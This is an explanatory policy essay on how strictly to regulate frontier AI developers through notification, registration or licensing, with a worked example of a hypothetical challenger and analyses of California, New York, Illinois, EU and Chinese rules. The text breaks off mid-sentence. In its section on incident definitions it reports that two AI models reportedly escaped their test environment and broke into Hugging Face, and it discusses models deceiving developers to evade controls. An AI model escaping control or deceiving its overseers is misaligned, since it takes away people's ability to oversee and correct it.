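# Notification, registration or licensing: how strictly to regulate frontier AI developers, and what each choice costs new entrants

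## The three tiers and the companies they apply to

Frontier AI regulation means the rules, in force or proposed, for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. Some of the abilities that make them useful to a chemist or a network engineer could also help someone make a poison or break into a hospital's computers. Governments therefore want to know about these models early, and some want the power to prevent or delay their release.

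Governments can choose among three instruments of increasing strictness. *Notification* requires developers to tell an authority about certain events, such as an upcoming release or a safety incident, without having to wait for an answer. *Registration* requires developers to be on an official list before operating, and the authority adds anyone who files complete information. *Licensing*, or prior approval, bans developers from training or releasing a model until the authority approves it, case by case. Stricter tiers let the authority prevent more harm, but they also cost developers more, and the cost falls unevenly among them.

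### Frontier models, incumbents and challengers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from very broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. The definition includes "could" because new abilities sometimes appear without warning, and a definition that required proof of danger would cover a model only after it had caused damage.

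Anderljung and colleagues conceded that this was too vague for a statute. Lawmakers need something they can count, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. The 2023 paper mentioned 10^26 operations as probably more than any model had used up to then. Another option is to count spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offered sample wording that would cover a company spending more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They distrust compute as a measure because developers now get much of a model's ability from other techniques, such as giving it more time to work on an answer.

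Few companies develop frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten, and the price of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Two years earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had written of tens of millions. An *incumbent* is a developer already selling frontier models. A *challenger* is one trying to reach the frontier, usually with little revenue and limited cash. *Entry cost* is what a challenger must spend or forgo to compete, and a rule raises that cost when it burdens challengers more than incumbents. If both must wait six weeks to release a model, the incumbent can keep selling last year's model, while the challenger may have nothing to sell.

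### What silence means

The tiers differ mainly in what happens if the authority does nothing. Under notification, a developer that has filed can proceed unless the authority stops it, whereas under licensing it must wait for the authority's approval. Registration works much like notification if the statute treats a complete filing as entry on the list. If the company must instead wait for confirmation, a slow office can delay a release even though the office has no power to refuse it.

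American drug law has at different times let new drugs be sold by default and required a decision from the regulator. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts that the liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and that more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before sale. But according to the Food and Drug Administration's own history, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Amendments in 1962 instead required the agency to make an affirmative decision.

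The 1938 arrangement combined two devices that can be added to any filing duty. A *waiting period* is a fixed time after notification during which the company may not proceed. *Deemed clearance* means the company may proceed if the regulator has not objected by the end of that period. The combination falls between notification and licensing. It can work, as it did before the 1962 change when Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, rejected the application for thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. But the 1938 rule worked only if an official objected in time, so an overworked official could let a bad drug through. Under the 1962 rule, an overworked official delays a good drug instead.

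### Five questions for placing a rule

Legislators do not use the three names consistently, so it is safer to ignore a rule's title and ask:

1. May the developer proceed without a reply?
2. Can the authority refuse?
3. On what criteria?
4. Who carries the burden of proof?
5. What appeal exists?

Dunmore is a hypothetical company with 80 staff, no revenue and enough cash for eleven months. It has trained its first model and wants to start selling access to it on 1 June.

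| | Notification | Registration | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed without a reply? | Yes | Yes, if a complete filing counts as entry | No |
| Can the authority refuse? | No | Only an incomplete filing | Yes |
| Criteria | None | Completeness of the form | Whether the evidence shows the model to be safe enough |
| Burden of proof | On the authority, if it wants to stop the launch under some other law | On Dunmore for the form; on the authority for anything more | On Dunmore, for safety |
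| Appeal | Against a fine for a late or false filing | Against a refusal to enter a complete filing | Against a refusal and, if the statute allows, against delay |

Under a notification duty, Dunmore sends its form in May and launches on 1 June whether or not anyone has read it. An official who later finds the test results alarming must look for a power elsewhere in the law and make the case for using it. Registration would involve more paperwork. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, found that most proposals for a register would require details of a model's design, size, training process and training data. Dunmore would still know in advance that it will be registered. Under a licence, approval is uncertain, and Dunmore cannot launch on 1 June if the decision is still pending.

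Licensing criteria vary a good deal. Guha and colleagues contrast occupational licences, where an applicant typically meets set education and examination requirements, with export licences, which officials grant case by case. The more exact the criteria, the better Dunmore and its investors can predict the outcome, and a licence with purely mechanical criteria would feel much like registration with a demanding form. Such criteria are hard to write for AI, because a general-purpose model has no single use that a test could imitate in the way a crash test imitates a crash. Guha and colleagues doubt that a regulator can write good approval standards without knowing how a model will be used.

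On appeals, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation has enough procedure to protect a developer with a grievance, even if American free-speech law covers language models. That may well be right as constitutional law, but how long an appeal takes matters more to Dunmore. A company with eleven months of cash gets little from an appeal that takes twelve, whereas an incumbent has enough money to wait for a ruling.

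The questions also help identify mislabelled rules. American pesticide "registration" is a licence, as Guha and colleagues point out, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the costs and benefits of each product before approving it. The Foreign Agents Registration Act is correctly named. People who agree to act for a foreign principal must file within ten days and may not do the work unregistered. A wilful violation can bring five years in prison, but the Act is still a registration rule because the government does not choose who may register.

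Some proposals would move companies from one tier to the next over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually obtain approval for particular runs. The second step is notification with more paperwork if the regulator merely receives the argument, but it is licensing, whatever the statute calls it, if the company cannot start the run until the regulator finds the argument convincing.

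### Company, training run, internal use, release

A rule also needs an object, and there are four candidates. Any tier can attach to any of them.

Release is the most familiar point at which to regulate, and the closest to how drugs are regulated. A company can keep the model on its own computers and sell access through a website or a programming interface, which lets it withdraw or repair the model later. Or it can publish the *weights*, the large set of numbers that determines how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify this open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. A notice filed after release would come too late to prevent this, so a government worried about open weights has to act beforehand.

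*Certified Safe* proposes that developers get the regulator's permission twice, before training and again before deployment. The earlier permission is mainly a response to the risk of theft. A model's weights are in effect a single computer file, and whoever steals it gets the trained model without paying for the training. According to Anderljung and colleagues, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had leaked them onto several websites.

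Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, rejects this reasoning. Howard argues that a model does nothing until somebody uses it, so developing one cannot be harmful, and the law should regulate uses. This argument holds only while the developer controls who uses the model. Howard also stresses how easily people can copy a model once they have its weights, and this ease of copying is the strongest reason to care about security during training.

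A rule that applies only from release does not cover internal use, which falls between training and release. Developers use models inside the company, sometimes for months, and may never sell them. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets, or one whose faulty model helps to build its successors and monitor the company's security. Internal use is hard to detect, and *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the firm, first among the five main obstacles to its scheme.

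Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company as a whole, as American law does with many banks and insurers. Some of the dangers they list aren't tied to a particular model: an employee who sabotages safety systems, a stolen research secret, a board that quietly abolishes its own safety committee. Their argument determines which companies a rule covers, but not how strict it should be.

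Whether a licence covers a model or a company also affects competition. Licensing each model burdens every developer repeatedly, including incumbents. A company licence has to be obtained only once, so established firms can then forget about it, while a challenger must apply when it has the least money. However, a spending threshold as high as $1 billion would exempt most challengers until they could afford the licence.

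### The 2023 proposal and the first objection

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by 24 authors from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It predates the state reporting laws and the federal release reviews of 2026. The paper proposed three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of making developers comply. Licensing was one option for the third, alongside voluntary certification and a supervisory authority with the power to fine.

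Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious about licences than their critics sometimes suggest, and thought them warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They wrote that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. To protect competition, they asked that requirements not weigh too heavily on new entrants and suggested subsidies for smaller organisations.

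Howard, whom the paper thanks for feedback, objected to this the same month. He argued that under a licensing regime a newcomer must ask permission to build a model as good as the best existing one, while the companies that already have such models carry on. The licensing body would also become enormously powerful and an obvious target for *regulatory capture*, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator. Howard opposed not only licences but any rule about making models safe during development, though in his essay he supported compulsory disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure.

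The complaint is much older than AI. The Institute for Justice's *Thinkers of Freedom and IJ* quotes Milton Friedman's view that licensing almost inevitably becomes a tool by which producers obtain a monopoly. It adds the modern example of state funeral boards, where funeral directors held five of the seven seats in Oklahoma and six of seven in Tennessee. An AI authority would not have to give its licensees seats, but it would need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the incumbents. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that a regulator short of expertise is easier to capture.

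Howard described a mechanism but did not measure it. Guha and colleagues, who reviewed research on licensing in medicine and other trades, also expect licences to harm competition more than registration or disclosure would. But they think the milder tiers can harm it too. A register with onerous entry requirements would also concentrate development in large organisations, and a disclosure duty can work as a ban if complying is expensive enough.

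## Writing a notification duty

Depending on its wording, a notification duty can require little more than a short form or, as Guha and colleagues warned, come close to a ban. The drafter has to decide which event triggers the duty, what the developer must send, how fast and to whom, who else may read it, and what penalty the developer faces for failing to notify.

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written notification duties for frontier AI. The three state laws cover *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. They put extra duties on *large frontier developers*, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act covers *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

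| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about a model | Public report at release | Public report at release | Public report at release | Filing within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of knowing the model will cross it |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
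| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m |
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Mostly starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | In force, with fines since August 2026 |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a reworked version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in two stages, according to another firm, Wilson Sonsini. A federal law could still override all three state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would bar states from specifically regulating model development for three years.

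### The trigger

A notice at the start of training gives the earliest warning. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, how they were protecting its weights, and how it had performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Its federal successor, created by an order of June 2026, is voluntary. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it lets certain developers share models with the government for security testing before release.

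The EU now comes closest to a training trigger. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of the amended text, gives a developer two weeks to notify after its model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. A company that has booked the computers for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows before the run starts that its model will cross the threshold. In the same filing, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but this doesn't suspend any of its duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose argument succeeds is free of the extra duties from the day it is told of the decision. If the argument fails, the developer has owed those duties since the model crossed the threshold.

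The American states tied the duty to a model's release. A developer must publish its transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" making a new or substantially modified model available. No official receives an advance copy, even when the developer is about to publish the weights.

Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, but in New York the office has to agree to the change.

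Nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, so an early notice can contain little beyond the training run's size, dates and security. A drafter who wants both an early warning and a description of the finished model needs to require two filings, one before training and one after.

### The content

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists seven items for every frontier developer's transparency report: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. If Dunmore, the hypothetical challenger, trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, it could write this report in an afternoon, and an official would learn almost nothing from it about the model's dangers.

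The useful content comes from large developers, who must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish a *frontier AI framework*, a set of written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. California defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

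The framework has to cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights and the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous. The developer picks the thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to work out a policy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the resulting light-touch approach, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

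But a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise as little as possible. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes this slightly harder by requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, where California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A list of minimum commitments would make it harder still, but would bring back the detailed rules that AEI wants to avoid.

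EU notifications are short by design. The developer sends the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. It also keeps a technical file on the model's design, training process, data, computing and energy use, and hands it over if the AI Office requests it. This seems sensible for a small authority, which needs to read the file only when a notification raises concerns.

### The deadline and the recipient

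An incident report in California or New York includes only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The report is short enough to make a tight deadline manageable, and developers can amend it later.

The start of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 10 June, engineers at Dunmore find good evidence that their model escaped their control and injured someone. In New York and Illinois, the report is due by 9 a.m. on 13 June, because the 72-hour period begins once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so Dunmore would have until 25 June. The statute does not define discovery, and a company might argue that it discovered nothing until its internal inquiry ended. If the incident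 poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The EU standard, "without undue delay", bends to the circumstances, but it doesn't tell a company with one lawyer when it is late.

California chose its emergency services office to receive notifications. The office has experience of disasters but must find people who can judge a model. New York put its new office inside its financial regulator. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis, credits that regulator with almost a decade at the forefront of cybersecurity enforcement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sends each report to the state's emergency agency and to the attorney general, who can sue. The European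 Commission takes filings through a confidential platform called EU SEND.

A developer that sells everywhere may therefore have to report one incident to several authorities by different deadlines. The state laws partly address this by letting each state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. New York still requires a copy of every report, but California does not, so its office could see fewer incidents than before.

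### Confidentiality and penalties

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. An account of how someone defeated a safeguard would help the next attacker, and developers write more candidly when journalists and competitors cannot obtain the reports. California and Illinois also clearly exempt the quarterly summaries on internal use. New York evidently meant to do the same, but its exemption cites section 1421 of the Act, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422.

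Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The public learns about incidents only through an annual, anonymised report, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier companies, officials may have to remove a lot of detail to keep them anonymous. Challengers lose the most from this because incumbents can learn from their own past incidents, while a challenger like Dunmore has none. A drafter could require the authority to send technical lessons, without names, to every covered developer soon after each incident.

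New York's penalties are modest. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Before the amendments, both limits were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $300 million.

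In all three states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although every frontier developer must report incidents. Dunmore must therefore report within 72 hours, but faces no fine under the reporting laws if it fails to. This spares small companies, but their models can be as dangerous as those of large ones, and California's legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller firms may pose catastrophic risks in future. Scaling the fine to revenue or spending would be a better form of leniency than setting no fine.

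### How notification fails, and what might fix it

The most serious weakness in the state laws is the definition of a *critical safety incident*. Three of its four branches require that harm has already happened, so a developer need not report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody has yet been hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether an event meets that standard.

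A case from July 2026 shows how much this leaves out. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's definition would cover the break-in only if it injured someone, caused damage on a catastrophic scale, or involved the models deceiving OpenAI in the way the fourth branch describes.

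The draft Great American AI Act would drop the requirement of actual harm. It would also drop the deception branch, which seems a mistake, since a drafter can keep that branch and still add thefts and escapes that harm nobody. A wider definition brings in more doubtful cases. DWT already advises companies to build procedures for telling a technical bug from a reportable incident. Official worked examples would help a small firm more than more qualifiers in the statute. New York's office can issue such examples under its broad rulemaking power. California's office lacks that power, and SB 53's required yearly review of definitions covers who is a frontier developer but not what counts as an incident.

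Even a clear report achieves little if the recipient cannot follow it up. California's emergency office must review incident reports and may pass them on, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand documents or test a model. The Commission has had such powers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was reporting that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

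Illinois uses private auditors instead. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to its unredacted files. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, which may be weak. The federal draft would go further by requiring auditors to hold a government licence, report every six months and judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

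A notification duty also requires staff to read the filings. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Ten large developers filing quarterly summaries would produce 40 a year, which a few people could read in full. It is harder to find staff who can tell when a summary leaves out the important experiment. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, which gives the offices money to hire. The state laws require officials to review incident reports but not quarterly summaries. Requiring officials to answer each summary in writing within, say, 30 days would fill that gap and leave a record of who read what.

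Failure to report is the hardest violation to detect. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. Developers have reasons to stay silent, because a report can damage their reputation or reveal that they broke their own framework, which is a separate violation. Only if the silence is discovered does a large developer in California risk a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

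Larger fines would help only if regulators also had other sources of information. The three states accept incident reports from members of the public. California and Illinois also forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as well as complaint forms for the public and for companies that build on others' models. If a developer never notifies the Commission of a model, the Commission can classify the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. Lawmakers could also promise that a prompt and honest report will not by itself be grounds for a fine.

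### What reporting costs, and who pays

The statutes contain no cost figures, but their wording shows which costs are fixed and which grow with the company. Any covered developer needs a lawyer who understands the definitions and an engineer who can investigate an alarm within 72 hours, however many customers it has. Suppose the two together cost $600,000 a year and Dunmore spends $5 million a month. They would add 1% to its spending and shorten its eleven months of cash by about three days. The same sum is 0.006% of an incumbent's $10 billion in annual revenue. The burden is heavier for Dunmore, but a month's delay to a launch would hurt it much more.

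In the states, the costs that grow with a company fall almost entirely on large developers, because only they owe frameworks, risk summaries, quarterly filings, audits and fees. Dunmore would face more in Europe. Under the AI Act, any developer of a systemic-risk model above the threshold, regardless of revenue, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, track serious incidents and protect it against theft. Filing the notice costs little compared with meeting these duties, which apply even if the model is published as open source.

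A challenger that succeeds in America takes on the other costs all at once. Illinois counts revenue over the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million becomes a large developer the following 1 January. From 2028, its audit duty begins 90 days after that date. It must also pay a "pro rata" share of the regulator's expenses, but neither New York nor Illinois specifies in its statute what the share is proportional to. If ten companies split a $5 million budget equally, each pays $500,000, which is 0.1% of revenue for a newcomer with $500 million and 0.001% for an incumbent with $50 billion. Setting each share in proportion to revenue would remove this difference.

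## Setting up a register

A regulator that relies on notification alone doesn't know which developers have failed to report. Suppose New York's office receives six quarterly risk summaries. If it has a list of eight large developers, an official can call the other two that afternoon. Without the list, the office might assume that every large developer has reported.

A register gives officials a list of frontier AI developers and a named person to call at each one, which helps if one developer finds a flaw that its rivals' models probably share. If entries include ownership, officials can see when a competitor or a foreign government has bought into a developer. Registration also gives a company a status it can lose. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that states already use registration this way in law, medicine and securities brokerage, where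 people who violate professional standards can lose the right to practise.

A company that ignores its reporting duties may well ignore the register too, so officials still need other evidence, such as published revenue or a model on sale, to find companies that have not registered.

### New York's section 1428

Hadfield found it striking that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI. New York is now starting one under section 1428 of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

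Subdivision 1 bans large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the office's costs. Because the ban covers development and operation, a company cannot put off registering until release.

Dunmore has no revenue and would not have to register. But the revenue test also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. If a retailer with $2 billion in annual sales bought Dunmore, Dunmore would have to register before it had sold anything.

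The office will therefore have no list of the smaller developers, although they too must report safety incidents. A free, one-page entry in the register for each of them would fix this at almost no cost.

The timing is also difficult for newly large developers, because the filing duty has no grace period. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, and from that day it may not operate its model without a filing. The subdivision opens with "Except as otherwise provided in this section", but the section provides no exceptions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), a federal bill known as the FRONTIER Act, would give a newly large developer at least 90 days to meet a comparable duty, publishing its safety framework.

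*Subdivision 2* requires renewal every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the filed information changes materially. It also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so officials can lengthen the form.

*Subdivision 3* requires at least the company's names, its addresses, three contacts and its owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more, and everyone who did so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer lists only holders of 50% or more, which few public companies have. Challengers are usually private, so they do more of this work. A funding round that brings in a new 5% investor would probably count as a material change, and a young company may have such a round every year.

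*Subdivision 4* charges large developers for the cost of running the scheme, in "pro rata shares".

Subdivision 5 lets the office, after notice and a hearing, fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. That is $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The office can also collect an amount equal to the company's unpaid share of costs. Without that power, a company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to register. The attorney general could arguably seek the Act's larger penalties as well, since they cover failure to transmit a required document. The subdivision contains a drafting error, because it penalises people who operate a "large frontier model", a term missing from the definitions in the amending act that the New York State Senate published.

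*Subdivision 6* requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Customers and competitors can then notice if a developer is missing. Private investors will want to know whether the office may also publish the ownership information, which the subdivision does not specify.

Section 1428 gives the office no power to refuse, suspend or cancel a filing. A large developer that files and pays may proceed without waiting for a reply, which makes this a true register under the five questions in the first section.

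The office, called DIGIT, opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That gave companies 52 days before the deadline of 1 January 2027. On 17 November the attorney general announced a separate unit to prosecute violations, and was still hiring for it. DIGIT itself made its first full-time hire only in September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A small staff can check whether forms are complete, but would struggle to judge the models they describe.

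### Splitting the bill

Section 1428 does not specify what the shares are proportional to, so the office must choose a method, and its choice makes a large difference to a newcomer.

Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five companies register, with revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion. Later, five more companies register, each with revenue of $1 billion.

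| | Largest company pays | A $1 billion company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies, equal shares | $2m | $2m |
| Five companies, by revenue | $5m | $100,000 |
| Ten companies, equal shares | $1m | $1m |
| Ten companies, by revenue | $4.76m | about $95,000 |

If five companies split the cost equally, the smallest pays 0.2% of its revenue, fifty times the 0.004% that the largest pays. If they are charged in proportion to revenue, each pays 0.01% of it.

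Equal shares also make each company's bill hard to predict, because it depends on how many others register. If two of the five companies merged, the other three would each pay $2.5 million instead of $2 million. Under the revenue method, the merger would not change their bills.

Charging by revenue is also difficult. If the office counted affiliates' sales, as the Act requires when determining which developers are large, the retailer that bought Dunmore would pay for AI oversight based on its grocery sales. Counting only AI revenue would be fairer, but companies would then dispute which revenue comes from AI.

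The Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, already charges cryptocurrency firms for their supervision. Dodd Frank Update, a news service on financial regulation, reports that each licensed firm receives four estimated quarterly bills and a fifth at the end of the year that corrects them. If DIGIT copies this, a newcomer will have to budget for both the estimates and the correction. The department should use its rulemaking power to settle the billing formula before it sends the first bill.

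The law should also treat the charge as an ordinary debt. Under subdivision 1, payment is a condition of operating, so a company that disputes its bill risks breaking the ban on unregistered development.

### Registering models instead of companies

New York's form identifies the developer but collects almost no information about what it has built. In July 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry in which developers would enter each of their most advanced models before offering it in the country. They would disclose the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, where the data came from, what tests they had run, and what they knew of its capabilities and risks. They would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test.

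The aim is what Hadfield calls *legibility*, a term from the political scientist James Scott for the state's ability to see what it governs. Hadfield and colleagues put the first threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model available at the time, because governments lacked knowledge of anything larger, and they did not claim that danger began at that size. Only the government would see the entries, and Hadfield hopes that the registry's staff would gain enough expertise to start a specialist agency if evidence later showed that one was needed.

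*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-authored, develops the idea in more detail. It lists eleven kinds of information, adding items such as the model's architecture, the hardware, the security measures and any monitoring after release. Developers would check their entries twice a year. To limit paperwork, they could group models into families and maintain entries for only the most capable ones.

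Dunmore would have to do more for this registry than for New York's. It would have to file before 1 June, and again for each later model that qualified. Its engineers' records should already contain most of the information, so the work might take days. The larger risk is that registry staff take weeks to process the filing.

Both proposals rely on customers for enforcement. Companies that buy access to a model would have to check its registration or face a penalty, just as employers must check that a new employee may legally work in the country. Developers, including foreign ones, would have a strong incentive to register because they would otherwise lose their business customers. McKernon and colleagues would add fines set as a percentage of annual turnover. Dunmore has no turnover, so its fine would be zero, and the customer check would be the only real sanction for a company at that stage.

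But the check also means that a slow registry can delay sales. Even if a developer is legally registered once it files, a cautious customer will wait until the model appears on the list. If that takes six weeks, Dunmore faces a six-week delay that the statute doesn't require. An automatic receipt, with a number that customers can verify the same day, would prevent this.

Hadfield also wants registration to serve as an "off-switch". If officials detected a serious enough risk, they could suspend a model's registration, and customers would have to stop using it. Software could check a model's status every time it sends a request. That would make suspension fast, but a fault in the registry could interrupt thousands of products at once. Letting customers rely on the previous day's status would avoid this, but could delay an emergency suspension by a day. Suspension would be less effective against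 open-weight models, since companies that have already downloaded a copy can keep running it. Hadfield leaves open whether those companies should have to check the model's registration.

This power is worth having, but it goes beyond keeping a list. In Hadfield's example, one developer discloses a dangerous capability that others have not yet tested for. Officials might then suspend the others' models until those developers had tested them. A suspension would leave Dunmore, which has only one model, with nothing to sell in the meantime.

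### How a register becomes a licence

A register becomes a licence when officials can refuse or delay entry because of what they think of the model. A statute gives them this power, even without using the word "refuse", if it makes a company wait for confirmation and lets officials decide when a filing is complete.

Suppose Dunmore files on 1 May and the office replies on 30 May that the description of its safety tests is insufficient. Dunmore sends more information, and after another 30 days the office asks about the training data. Three such rounds would use about three of Dunmore's eleven months of cash. Because the office has not refused to register Dunmore, there may be no decision to appeal.

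China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, create something close to a register. Providers must file within ten working days of starting a service. The authorities then have 30 working days to register the filing or, if it is incomplete, explain what is missing. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply this filing duty to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public, and also require a security assessment.

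The assessment turns registration into licensing, because a company has to pass a test of its model's answers and have officials accept the result. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers were to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The standard listed 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates core socialist values. Companies have treated the assessment as a licence application. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, once the authorities had cleared it.

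The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, counted 302 generative AI services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Prior approval evidently did not limit the market to a few companies. But the count excludes applicants that gave up or are still waiting, and it includes many services far from the frontier, so it does not show how many challengers the system kept out.

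China has a lighter procedure for products that use a model already on file. Companies register these products with a local office, and they registered 105 in 2024. This is sensible because officials don't have to assess the same model twice, but it also makes renting an established company's model easier than building a competing one.

The FRONTIER Act bill would create an explicit licence, though for auditors rather than developers. Before licensing an auditing organisation, a Commerce Department official would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate". A register with a word like "adequate" in its entry conditions has become a licence, because judging adequacy is the work of a licensing authority.

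### Drafting a register that stays one

The open-ended form is the weak point of New York's otherwise restrained law. Officials could use it to ask for test results or a description of safeguards. They could not refuse the filing under section 1428, but they could dispute whether it was complete, and a developer without a complete filing may not operate. According to Spangler, Governor Hochul has already said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". If the state wants such a requirement, it should adopt a safety rule with its own criteria and appeal process rather than add the requirement to the form.

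A legislature can prevent most of this drift with a few sentences in the statute:

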